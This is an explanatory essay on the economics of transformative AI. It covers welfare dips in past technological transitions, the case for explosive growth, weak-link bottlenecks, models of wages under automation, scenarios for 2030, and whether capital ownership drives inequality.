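The earlier transition to farming may have brought a much longer dip in welfare. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, starting roughly 12,000 years ago. The world's population then grew from a few million to a couple of hundred million by the time of the Roman Empire, but people's health seems to have worsened. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), a collection edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, compared skeletons from before and after the change in many regions. In most regions, farmers had more signs of infection, anaemia and interrupted growth. Likely causes include a narrower diet and diseases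 that spread more easily in permanent settlements.

*The Osteological Paradox* (Wood et al., 1992) showed why such comparisons of skeletons can mislead. A disease marks bone only if the patient survives long enough, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone relatively robust, and an unmarked one to someone who died quickly. Average age at death is also unreliable. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, researchers estimated that life expectancy fell from 26 to 19 years as people turned to maize. But a higher birth rate lowers the average age at death even if the risk of dying at each age stays the same, because there are more children and so more child deaths.

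Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted, and found that early farmers were about 4 centimetres shorter than expected, relative to earlier hunter-gatherers. Health therefore probably fell with the shift to farming, at least in Europe, though the size of the fall is uncertain. Whether overall welfare fell depends partly on how one values the existence of many more people, which a per-person average leaves out.

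### The twentieth century

The twentieth century looks much smoother than either case. Life expectancy in Britain rose from under 50 in 1900 to about 78 in 2000, while incomes multiplied and working hours fell. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) attributes much of the rise in wages to new kinds of work, which had become more plentiful from the second half of the nineteenth century. Electricity and the telephone, for example, created jobs for engineers and operators. Public health improvements, including clean water, vaccination and later antibiotics, contributed at least as much as higher wages to longer lives.

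The rise in welfare looks smooth partly because we are looking at rich countries over long periods. Famine killed tens of millions of people in China between 1959 and 1961. In Russia, male life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, as the Soviet system collapsed. These disasters came from bad policy and failing institutions rather than new technology, and they show how quickly welfare can fall even in an economy with modern machinery and medicine. Even in rich countries, the link between productivity and pay has weakened, and Kishtainy notes that real wages in many of them have been flat since the late twentieth century.

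### What carries over to AI

AI is spreading much faster than steam did. That could make a pause in welfare growth shorter, since the gains would arrive sooner, but also harsher. The weavers fared badly even though their trade shrank over decades. A trade can shrink over 40 years largely by not replacing people who retire, but if it shrinks over five, most of its members have to find other work in mid-career.

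Institutions are a reason for more optimism, at least in democracies. Most British workers in 1820 could not vote, and MIT stresses that they had no legal right to bargain collectively. Poor relief was meagre, and Parliament made it harsher in 1834. Rich countries now have pensions, unemployment insurance and public health care, and the blog Conversable Economist adds that governments can now use active labour-market policies, such as retraining. These systems could prevent a repeat of the weavers' poverty even if wages fell, provided governments kept funding them. Many poorer countries have much less protection, and some could lose jobs to AI systems whose profits go to companies abroad.

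The analogy with earlier transitions is weakest on new work. Allen argues that wages recovered because machines still required workers, so adding capital eventually made labour more valuable. For Acemoglu and Johnson, recovery required new tasks that people could do and machines could not. Present-day AI could still follow either path, because much work is physical or involves personal care. Transformative AI could by definition do nearly all the new tasks too, and more capital might then replace workers instead of raising their pay. British employers in 1840, most of them outside the factories, still needed millions of workers. No earlier transition shows what happens to wages when employers no longer need them, so economists use models to study that case.

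## Could output grow explosively, and what would prevent it?

World output grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. At 30 percent a year, it would double in less than three. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) takes 30 percent as the threshold for explosive growth and concludes that the world could plausibly cross it by 2100, though this is far from certain. The argument rests on a feedback loop. In the past, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. AI might restart this loop if higher output could fund more AI systems that produce ideas as people did.

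### The feedback loop

Suppose a farmer invents a better plough. The same fields then feed more people, and some of those people have further ideas, which raise output again. Anyone can copy an idea, so a larger population both has more ideas and gets more use out of each one. Growth can therefore speed up each time this cycle repeats.

The loop weakened in the richest countries in the late nineteenth century. Until then, higher output had allowed the population to grow. Around 1880, by Davidson's dating, richer parents began having fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. Output still paid for machines and laboratories, but it no longer produced more people to work in them, and machines and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown at about 2 percent a year. On this theory, growth stays near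 that rate because the rising number of researchers offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If population growth slows further, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, so Davidson also considers stagnation plausible.

AI could restore the missing link. If AI systems can do research and other work, extra output can pay for more chips and robots, which do the work that extra people used to do. More ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more AI systems, which find more ideas. This loop could also run much faster, because a child takes more than twenty years to become a researcher, while a company can copy a trained model as soon as it has a computer to run it on.

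### What the long-run data show

Growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve called a power law to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Extended into the future, the curve reaches infinity in 2047.

On a curve of this kind, the growth rate doubles each time the number of years left until output becomes infinite halves. There were 82 years left in 1965 and 41 in 2006, so the growth rate should have doubled between those dates. Instead, it fell from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2000s.

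The early data are also weak. Nobody recorded output in 5000 BCE, so historians multiply a guess about population by a guess about incomes, which they usually put near subsistence. The ancient part of the curve therefore mostly reflects population. A single jump during the Industrial Revolution, from one fairly steady growth rate to another, might look much like continuous acceleration in data this rough.

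Davidson gives more weight to the steady 2 percent trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the accelerating trend over longer periods. The accelerating trend is a poor forecast, but its failure fits the theory behind it, because growth stopped accelerating soon after the link between output and population broke. However, that link broke only once, and other things changed in the same decades. Growth models are needed to assess whether machines could take the place of the missing people.

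### When growth accelerates

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they have since revised and published in 2026, treat the automation of production separately from the automation of research. The simplest case for production is one where machines can do everything that workers do:

Y = AK + BL

Here Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is what each machine produces, and B is what each worker produces. Suppose a machine produces enough in a year to pay for half of another machine, its owner reinvests 40 percent of that, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 15 percent a year, even without new ideas. This doesn't happen today because extra machines need people to run them. If machines also keep getting better, so that A rises, the growth rate goes up every year.

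Automating research alone is less certain to have this effect. In a standard model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

R^λ / T^β

where R is research effort and T the level of technology. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, R grows in line with output, and output grows in line with technology. Doubling T then doubles R, so growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

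In the best-known estimate, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, λ is about a third of β. If λ is 1 and β is 3, doubling technology doubles research effort but makes ideas eight times harder to find, so growth falls to a quarter of its previous rate. With these values, automated research could cause a burst of growth but could not sustain it without a growing population.

The two kinds of automation reinforce each other. Better technology raises output, some of the output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again. If α is the weight of capital in production and AI does all research, the condition for acceleration becomes

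λ / (1 − α) > β

With λ at 1 and β at 3, growth accelerates only if α is above two-thirds, and α is roughly a third today. If machines also do all production, α is 1 and growth accelerates however quickly ideas get harder to find, at least until natural resources run short.

Ideas may also be easier to find in the fields that matter most for AI. The efficiency of computer chips doubled about every 18 months while the research workforce behind it grew a fifth as fast, which implies that λ is about five times β. The ratio of λ to β also seems to be above one for software. These estimates may be too high because they treat all the progress as the result of chip designers' and programmers' own work, when some of it came from ideas borrowed from other fields.

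Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model those connections between fields. In their model, progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors reaches a singularity within six years. However, the simulation is simple and calibrated to recent trends in AI, which would have to continue for the result to hold.

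### How much one bottleneck can hold back

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones on why AI might not cause explosive growth. An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed near 2 percent. Jones attributes this to "weak links". An economy could have unlimited amounts of some things and still be held back by shortages of others, just as better engines would not have saved the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

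How much such shortages matter depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Imagine an economy where workers are the only input, their money wages stay fixed, and every task starts at a price of 1. AI then takes over tasks that account for a share s of spending and cuts their price to p. The price of a unit of overall output becomes

P = [s · p^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5, this is P = [s√p + (1 − s)]². If the automated tasks become free, p is zero and P = (1 − s)². Making half of all tasks free therefore cuts the price of output to a quarter. The same wages then buy four times as much, so output has risen fourfold. Making 90 percent of tasks free cuts the price to a hundredth and raises output a hundredfold.

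The fourfold rise has two sources. Output would double even if the displaced workers did nothing, because the free tasks are no longer scarce. It doubles again when those workers move to the remaining tasks, which doubles the number of people doing them. In their version, Jones and Tonetti (2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I*) hold the inputs to the remaining tasks fixed, which leaves out the gain from moving workers. The table gives both versions, including for σ = 0.3, the value they prefer.

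| Share of initial spending that becomes free | σ = 0.5, displaced workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, displaced workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Each figure is a one-off rise in the level of output. Growth continues only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks. If the share of tasks that need people halved every decade, output at σ = 0.5 would quadruple every decade as workers moved to the tasks that still needed them, which is growth of about 15 percent a year. Going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks automated would multiply output by as much as automating the first 90 percent did.

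Jones and Tonetti consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. GDP rises by only 18 percent if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the formula above, in which workers are the only input, would give a rise of nearly 80 percent. An office worker who retrains as an electrician would probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

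The evidence for a low σ is fairly good. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it that its share of income rose. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, despite enormous growth in computing power. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour also mostly find elasticities below one, and these should be upper limits on σ. But the figures describe computers that people had to program and operate, and AI that can run other machines might be easier to substitute for people.

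### Weak links over time

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain past growth. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth in US private business would not have happened. Past growth therefore came mostly from giving more tasks to improving machines, and AI would continue that process.

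The measure of automation comes from asking ChatGPT to list important tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in different years. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate the future in two ways. In the first, automation continues as it has in US private business. Growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, is close to 10 percent in 2040, and becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, both simulations eventually slow to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

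The first simulation sits just below the threshold for explosive growth. Its growth rate would eventually climb to 19 percent a year, although that would take a very long time. The second starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the historical rate.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because automation could happen earlier than either simulation allows. This is a reasonable objection to using history as a guide, because one AI system could take over many jobs at about the same time, whereas a combine harvester replaced workers in one kind of job and engineers had to design another machine for the next. Still, growth that fast would also require building robots, factories and power stations on a huge scale within fourteen years.

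Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that growth will accelerate only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, because someone still has to decide which hypothesis a computer should test. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough. The camps may disagree more about timing than about the principle, since both positions allow for explosive growth and make its date depend on how long it takes to automate the last human tasks.

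### Comparing the forecasts from models

As with the drawn paths, most of the difference between these results comes from what each model assumes AI can do.

| Model | Assumption about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Makes about 5 percent of work cheaper | Less than 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year for a decade |
| RAND, Tool World | Helps people but never replaces them | About 0.2 points above baseline growth |
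| RAND, Agent World | Can replace workers and researchers, and copy itself | 3.8 points a year above Tool World on average, median 2.6 |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | Continues past automation | 2.5 percent growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Makes all machines improve like computers | Almost 10 percent growth by 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Does all software research and 5 percent of other research | Singularity within six years |
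| GATE | Chosen by the user | No single forecast |

Acemoglu estimates that language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6 percent of the economy. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of about 14 percent gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66 percent over the decade. The savings figure comes from experiments with early chatbots, and the calculation leaves out any speed-up in research. Even for those early systems, economists dispute the inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of the inputs and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's annual rate.

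*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, compares two extremes from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, the supply of researchers can grow only as fast as the human population. In Agent World, more computing power means more workers and researchers. Sytsma ran the model many times with different inputs, and Agent World grew faster in about 98 percent of runs. The exceptions had inefficient agents and too little computing power. The two inputs that mattered most were how many agents a given amount of computing could support and how much the economy invested in computing.

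By 2045, output in Agent World is about 3.6 times that in Tool World. A steady growth gap of 3.8 points a year would compound to about 2.1 times over twenty years, so a minority of very fast runs probably accounts for the rest. The median gap of 2.6 points, which compounds to about 1.7 times, is a better guide to a typical run. Agent World also assumes that developers have made AI safe, so its results show what successful agents might be worth and leave out the risk that they cause a disaster.

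*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, models the loop in more detail. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which together determine how many tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available. More automation raises output, and part of that output goes back into AI. Users set assumptions about how much computing full automation would require, how well AI can substitute for people, and how much it costs to build capacity quickly. The model can include limits on energy and land, but leaves out shortages of training data and the appearance of new tasks. In the standard version, a planner who can foresee the future chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. Real investors can't be sure that a trillion-dollar data centre will pay off, so they would probably invest less and later. An optional setting adds that uncertainty.

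None of these models can predict when AI will be able to do a particular job, and neither can the Anthropic Institute scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

### Physical limits and saturated demand

Growth of 30 percent a year can't last long on one planet. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. If energy use rose in step with output at 30 percent a year, it would grow 5,000-fold in about 32 years. Output would be thousands of times larger by then, so this limit would eventually stop explosive growth but wouldn't prevent it from happening.

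Land and minerals could slow growth earlier. Their owners receive less than 5 percent of income today. If that share stayed at 5 percent and machines did everything else, each percentage point of technological progress would support about 20 points of growth. If resources proved harder to replace than this assumes, their share of income would rise and they too would limit growth. Trammell and Korinek still expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period first.

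Another objection is that people might run out of things to want. Somebody with ten free films to watch tonight gains little from an eleventh. But in the weak-links calculation, spending shifts from what has become abundant to what is still scarce, such as a nurse's time, so satisfied demand for films doesn't stop growth by itself. Rich people could also save instead of consuming, and their savings would pay for more machines.

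A ceiling on utility would not necessarily prevent explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek show that saving would continue to support accelerating growth for any constant value of γ, including values like 2 where utility is bounded, because the return on investment would keep rising. Growth would stall only if people's willingness to trade present for future consumption fell quickly enough as they got richer. Output could therefore grow explosively while welfare grew very little.

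### Regulation

Governments could prevent explosive growth. Several rich countries almost stopped building nuclear reactors for decades, although the technology worked. Laws could require a human doctor, judge or teacher, and each law would preserve a weak link. If these laws protected tasks that made up a tenth of initial spending, output could still rise 27-fold at σ = 0.3 or 100-fold at σ = 0.5, provided workers moved into the protected jobs. Growth would slow once output reached that level.

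Rules on building might matter more than rules on jobs. The loop needs chip factories, power stations and data centres, and a country that takes ten years to approve a power line cannot double its computing capacity every year. The usual reply is that less restrictive countries would race ahead and others would then relax their rules. This is plausible for military and commercial rivals but not certain, because a few countries control much of the supply of advanced chips and an agreement among them could slow everyone.

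### Slow experiments and the newest evidence

Research also needs experiments, many of which take a fixed amount of time. Adding scientists doesn't make a five-year drug trial finish sooner. If progress depends on steps that must happen in sequence, adding researchers eventually stops helping. Trammell and Korinek show that growth then has a ceiling, even if AI does all the research.

Past data can't show how close that ceiling is. The number of researchers has grown enormously while productivity growth has stayed roughly constant. This may be because ideas have become harder to find, or because most of the additional researchers have been getting in each other's way. Millions of AI researchers would help a great deal under the first explanation, but they would also get in each other's way under the second. Bloom and colleagues estimated only the ratio of λ to β, which is compatible with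 both explanations.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* argues that a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of dividing up research, because ways of dividing it have improved fast enough to keep pace. A sudden, large increase in AI researchers could outpace those improvements. But AI systems can exchange information much faster than people, and might divide a problem among thousands of copies with less waste.

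Producing more chips is the part of the loop that needs few experiments. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated Will AI Progress Accelerate* distinguishes it from improvements in software and chip technology, and puts the probability that it alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 80 percent. Factories that build more factories can grow without discoveries, like the machines in the first model above. But this requires AI to do the physical work of construction and manufacturing, where it is less advanced than in software.

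The supply of AI researchers could grow fast. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers. That capacity has been doubling every ten months.

AI systems are also taking on longer pieces of research work. *Automating AI Research*, by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), compares models by how long their tasks would take a person. That time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by early 2026, doubling every four or five months. Many of the tasks that make up AI research would take a person only a few hours. This is strong evidence that AI can contribute to its own development, though doing separate tasks doesn't show that it can run a research programme.

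*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that AI researchers already use AI to speed up their work but that observers disagree about what this means. Some see the beginning of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1964, and others see useful tools in a process that people still direct. Bottlenecks limit the speed-up inside a laboratory too. If writing code takes half the time of a project and running experiments takes the other half, AI that writes perfect code instantly can only double the pace. Going faster would require AI that chooses better experiments or needs fewer of them.

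## Would most people's incomes rise with output?

Output could grow many times over while most people earned no more than they do now. Employers pay a worker roughly what one more worker would add to output, and automation can raise or lower that amount. As machines take over some tasks, the tasks that still need people become scarce and valuable. But people who lose their tasks compete for the ones that remain, and once machines can do those too, human work is no longer scarce.

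### How automation can raise wages and then lower them

Suppose an economy has nine machines for every worker, and a machine matches a worker at any task it can do. As in the weak-links calculation, take σ = 0.5, so that more of one task is a poor substitute for another. Output per worker is then

Y = 1 / [a²/k + (1 − a)²]

where a is the share of tasks that machines can do and k is the number of machines per worker. The wage, meaning the output that one more worker would add, is (1 − a)² · Y². Both formulas hold until a reaches 90 percent, after which output and wages stay constant.

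| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Automation raises wages until about 70 percent of tasks are automated. Machines do the automated tasks in abundance, and people concentrate on the rest, where extra labour is worth a lot. Beyond 70 percent, wages fall as more people crowd into fewer tasks. At 90 percent, output has risen tenfold but wages are back at their starting level. The economy still needs people, but human tasks are no scarcer than machine tasks, so a worker earns only what a machine would.

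Building more machines can reverse the fall in wages as long as some tasks still need people. With 19 machines per worker and 90 percent of tasks automated, the wage climbs back to 3.6. Once machines can do every task, adding more of them raises output but leaves the wage at 1.

This is a simple case of the model Korinek and Suh (2024) use in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* to study what they call a race between automation and capital accumulation. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, and assume that the difficulty of the hardest task machines can do grows exponentially. In their business-as-usual scenario, harder tasks always remain for people, and output and wages keep growing at about the pace of the past century. In two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Output grows up to ten times faster,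 and wages collapse as full automation approaches.

In their fourth scenario, wages fall and then rise. AI quickly automates a large share of work, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first because the displaced workers are so numerous that labour is no longer scarce relative to capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, describes wages eventually rising above the return to capital and growing again.

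Long-run wages depend on how difficult human work can get and how common very hard tasks are. If human work has a maximum difficulty, wages collapse however much people save and invest. If it has no maximum but very hard tasks are rare, wages also collapse eventually. They rise forever only if enough hard tasks always remain. A maximum seems more plausible, because the human brain can perform only a finite amount of computation.

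Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks supported wages during past automation. Economists who expect the same with advanced AI might object that people will invent work that machines have never done. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, for instance, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. Their reply holds only if AI can do every elementary task.

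People could also choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also raise wages, but the economy would give up a growing share of its output. If land or minerals were scarce, output could stagnate while wages still collapsed.

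### Why total wages might not fall below their old level

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) concludes, more reassuringly, that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. In the paper's thought experiment, some workers set up a zone without AI and produce exactly what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, doing this cannot raise total output, so these workers must already add at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it, and their wages reflect that.

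This is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, because the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with those in an economy that has no computing at all. That economy is the top row of the table above, and the wage at full automation is no lower than the wage in that row, although it has fallen by more than three-quarters from its peak. Present-day workers already use computers and other machines, so their wages could fall a long way before reaching the guaranteed minimum. Restrepo also acknowledges that the argument fails if the AI-free zone has to compete with the AI economy for land, energy or other scarce inputs. The guarantee applies only to the sum of all wages, so some groups could lose heavily while others gained.

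In Restrepo's model, the most a worker can earn is the cost of the computing that would do the same work. That cost is above zero, since computing used to replace an accountant can't be used for something else. But this limit doesn't rise as the economy adds computers, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Some jobs, such as hospitality or crafts, might always be done by people if growth doesn't depend on them. They would still pay less than the cost of automating them, because otherwise firms would automate them.

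The path to that point could be smooth or jagged. If computing is scarce, firms automate each task only when they have enough computers to make it worthwhile. Total wages then rise throughout, although each occupation goes through periods of decline. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, a breakthrough can suddenly automate a task. Workers who lose the last task that only they could do take an immediate pay cut, while those whose tasks are still out of reach earn large temporary premiums.

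Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that Restrepo's predictions are for a world with abundant computing. By the 2023 estimate that Restrepo uses, the world's human brains together still performed thousands of times more operations per second than all its computers. The labour share could therefore take a long time to approach zero even after AGI arrives.

### Three scenarios for 2030

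The Anthropic Institute scenarios cover only the years to 2030, but they separate the workers who lose from those who gain. Korinek and colleagues divide American workers into two groups: the roughly 62 percent who do cognitive work, in management, the professions, sales and offices, and the rest, who include electricians, builders and care workers. AI affects only the first group's tasks.

Displaced cognitive workers, such as software engineers, need time to move into occupations such as electrician. Meanwhile, cheap cognitive work makes the economy bigger, which raises demand for electricians. Electricians are on the rising part of the wage curve in the earlier table, while software engineers are on the falling part.

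The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. The table gives the results for the start of 2030, with percentage changes relative to a path without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
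| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls by about a quarter while GDP rises by about a third. Owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain.

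Capital owners do so well partly because companies have little time to build before 2030. AI raises demand for computers and data centres faster than companies can build them, so those who own them earn high returns. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 10 percent above the no-AI path. It would be 30 percent above if companies could build as much as anyone wanted at an unchanged return, and 9 percent below if building were much slower than assumed.

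Whether cognitive workers lose mainly pay or jobs depends on how fast their wages adjust. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, their pay falls 42 percent below what it would have been without AI, and only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay ends up 3 percent above that level, but 24 percent are unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so "extreme" describes the size of the change, not its likelihood. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* quotes one of the economists, Peter McCrory, as saying the scenarios "are not predetermined".

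In August 2026 the team also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. They then ran the model on the responses from the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was a GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The typical respondent expected very capable AI but thought people would use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it. These public expectations are weak evidence about what will happen.

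Two simplifications probably make the scenarios overstate how well workers would do. In the model, an office worker who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage immediately, but studies find that displaced workers typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. The 34 percent gain for other workers depends on machines remaining unable to do their jobs, so it could be temporary.

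### What it would cost to compensate the losers

Without AI, cognitive workers' total pay would be about 37 percent of GDP in 2030 (62.4 percent of labour's 60 percent share). In the extreme scenario, their total pay is 31 percent lower because wages are lower and about a fifth of the jobs have gone. The loss equals 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP. GDP in that scenario is 32 percent larger than without AI, so a transfer of about 9 percent of it (11.6 divided by 132.4) would make up the loss.

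Everyone else's income, from wages and capital together, would then still be about 50 percent higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues write only that the rest of the economy would be "more than 20 percent" ahead, but their results imply the higher figure. If only owners of capital paid for the transfer, it would take about 16 percent of their income.

The transfer would be affordable in principle, but it would be roughly as large as Social Security and Medicare combined, and no country has ever made one that large in response to technological change. Most American regions that lost factories to Chinese competition did not receive full compensation, even though the country as a whole grew richer. A government would also have to decide who had lost a job because of AI, and taxes on capital might discourage some of the investment that produced the gain.

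Compensation is much harder if AI replaces many workers but does their jobs only slightly better. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which AI is as capable as in the substantial scenario, but it nearly always replaces people and creates no new tasks for them, and the supply of capital is slow to expand. In this example, GDP is 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, and protecting cognitive workers' incomes would take 84 percent of that gain.

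Existing programmes would pass on only part of the gains. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine four scenarios for the United States over 30 years, also without assigning probabilities. In the most equal one, AI adds half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth in most of the private sector, and everyone's income is about 16 percent higher by the end. In another, growth is the same but the top fifth of earners receive all of the extra income. In the harshest, growth is faster, there are 6 percent fewer workers, and the gains go only to owners of capital in the top fifth.

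Even in the most equal scenario, an economic boom would make people who have already retired poorer relative to everyone else under current Social Security rules. Their pensions rise with prices, and only new retirees' pensions follow wages. Congress could change the rules, and Dynan and colleagues note that it has usually kept most other kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP.

### Who would own the machines?

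If wages become a small part of income, the distribution of income depends mostly on who owns capital. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or wasteful heirs break up large fortunes, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. In the past, when there were more hammers than workers could use, extra hammers lost value and each worker became more valuable, so saving by the rich raised the wages of the poor. If robots can use the hammers, saving no longer raises wages in this way.

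If capital earns 10 percent a year, a family that saves four-fifths of its return gets 8 percent richer each year, and one that saves a fifth gets 2 percent richer. After 50 years, the ratio between their fortunes has grown 17-fold. A family without capital can build wealth from its wages when work pays well, but in a fully automated economy it would depend on inheritance, gifts or the state.

Ownership of capital is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because capital can move to wherever taxes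 are low.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates the claim that the labour share will go to zero from the claim about the tax. The distinction is useful because the labour share could go to zero without extreme inequality if most people owned capital, for example through a public investment fund.

The labour share might not vanish. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* reports that it falls towards zero in every standard model of sufficiently advanced automation. But if people insisted on human performers, teachers or priests and spent 30 percent of their income on them, the labour share would stay near 30 percent however productive machines became. Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor for lack of a human touch. Parents probably wouldn't, but people already pay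 far more for a concert than for a recording of the same music.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists further assumptions behind Trammell and Patel's forecast. People must remain the main owners of capital, control it sensibly when machines are smarter than they are, and keep respecting property claims of any size forever. Governments must also redistribute little. The assumption about property looks especially doubtful over a century, since wars, revolutions and new taxes have broken up many earlier fortunes. However, Trammell and Patel expect AI to make the world more stable, and their forecast depends on this.

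*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that inequality might also rise and then fall if some essential tasks always need people. A few companies own the leading AI systems, so inequality grows while those systems earn a rising share of income. Eventually AI services become so abundant that income shifts back to human work, which is still scarce. If every task is automated instead, computers and robots become the scarce factor, and income inequality rises to the level of inequality in capital ownership, possibly exceeding it for a time.

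Growiec and colleagues assume that capital stays as unequally distributed as it is now. Trammell and Patel expect its distribution to become more unequal as the richest families save and reinvest, so they think inequality would keep growing even after the labour share reached zero.

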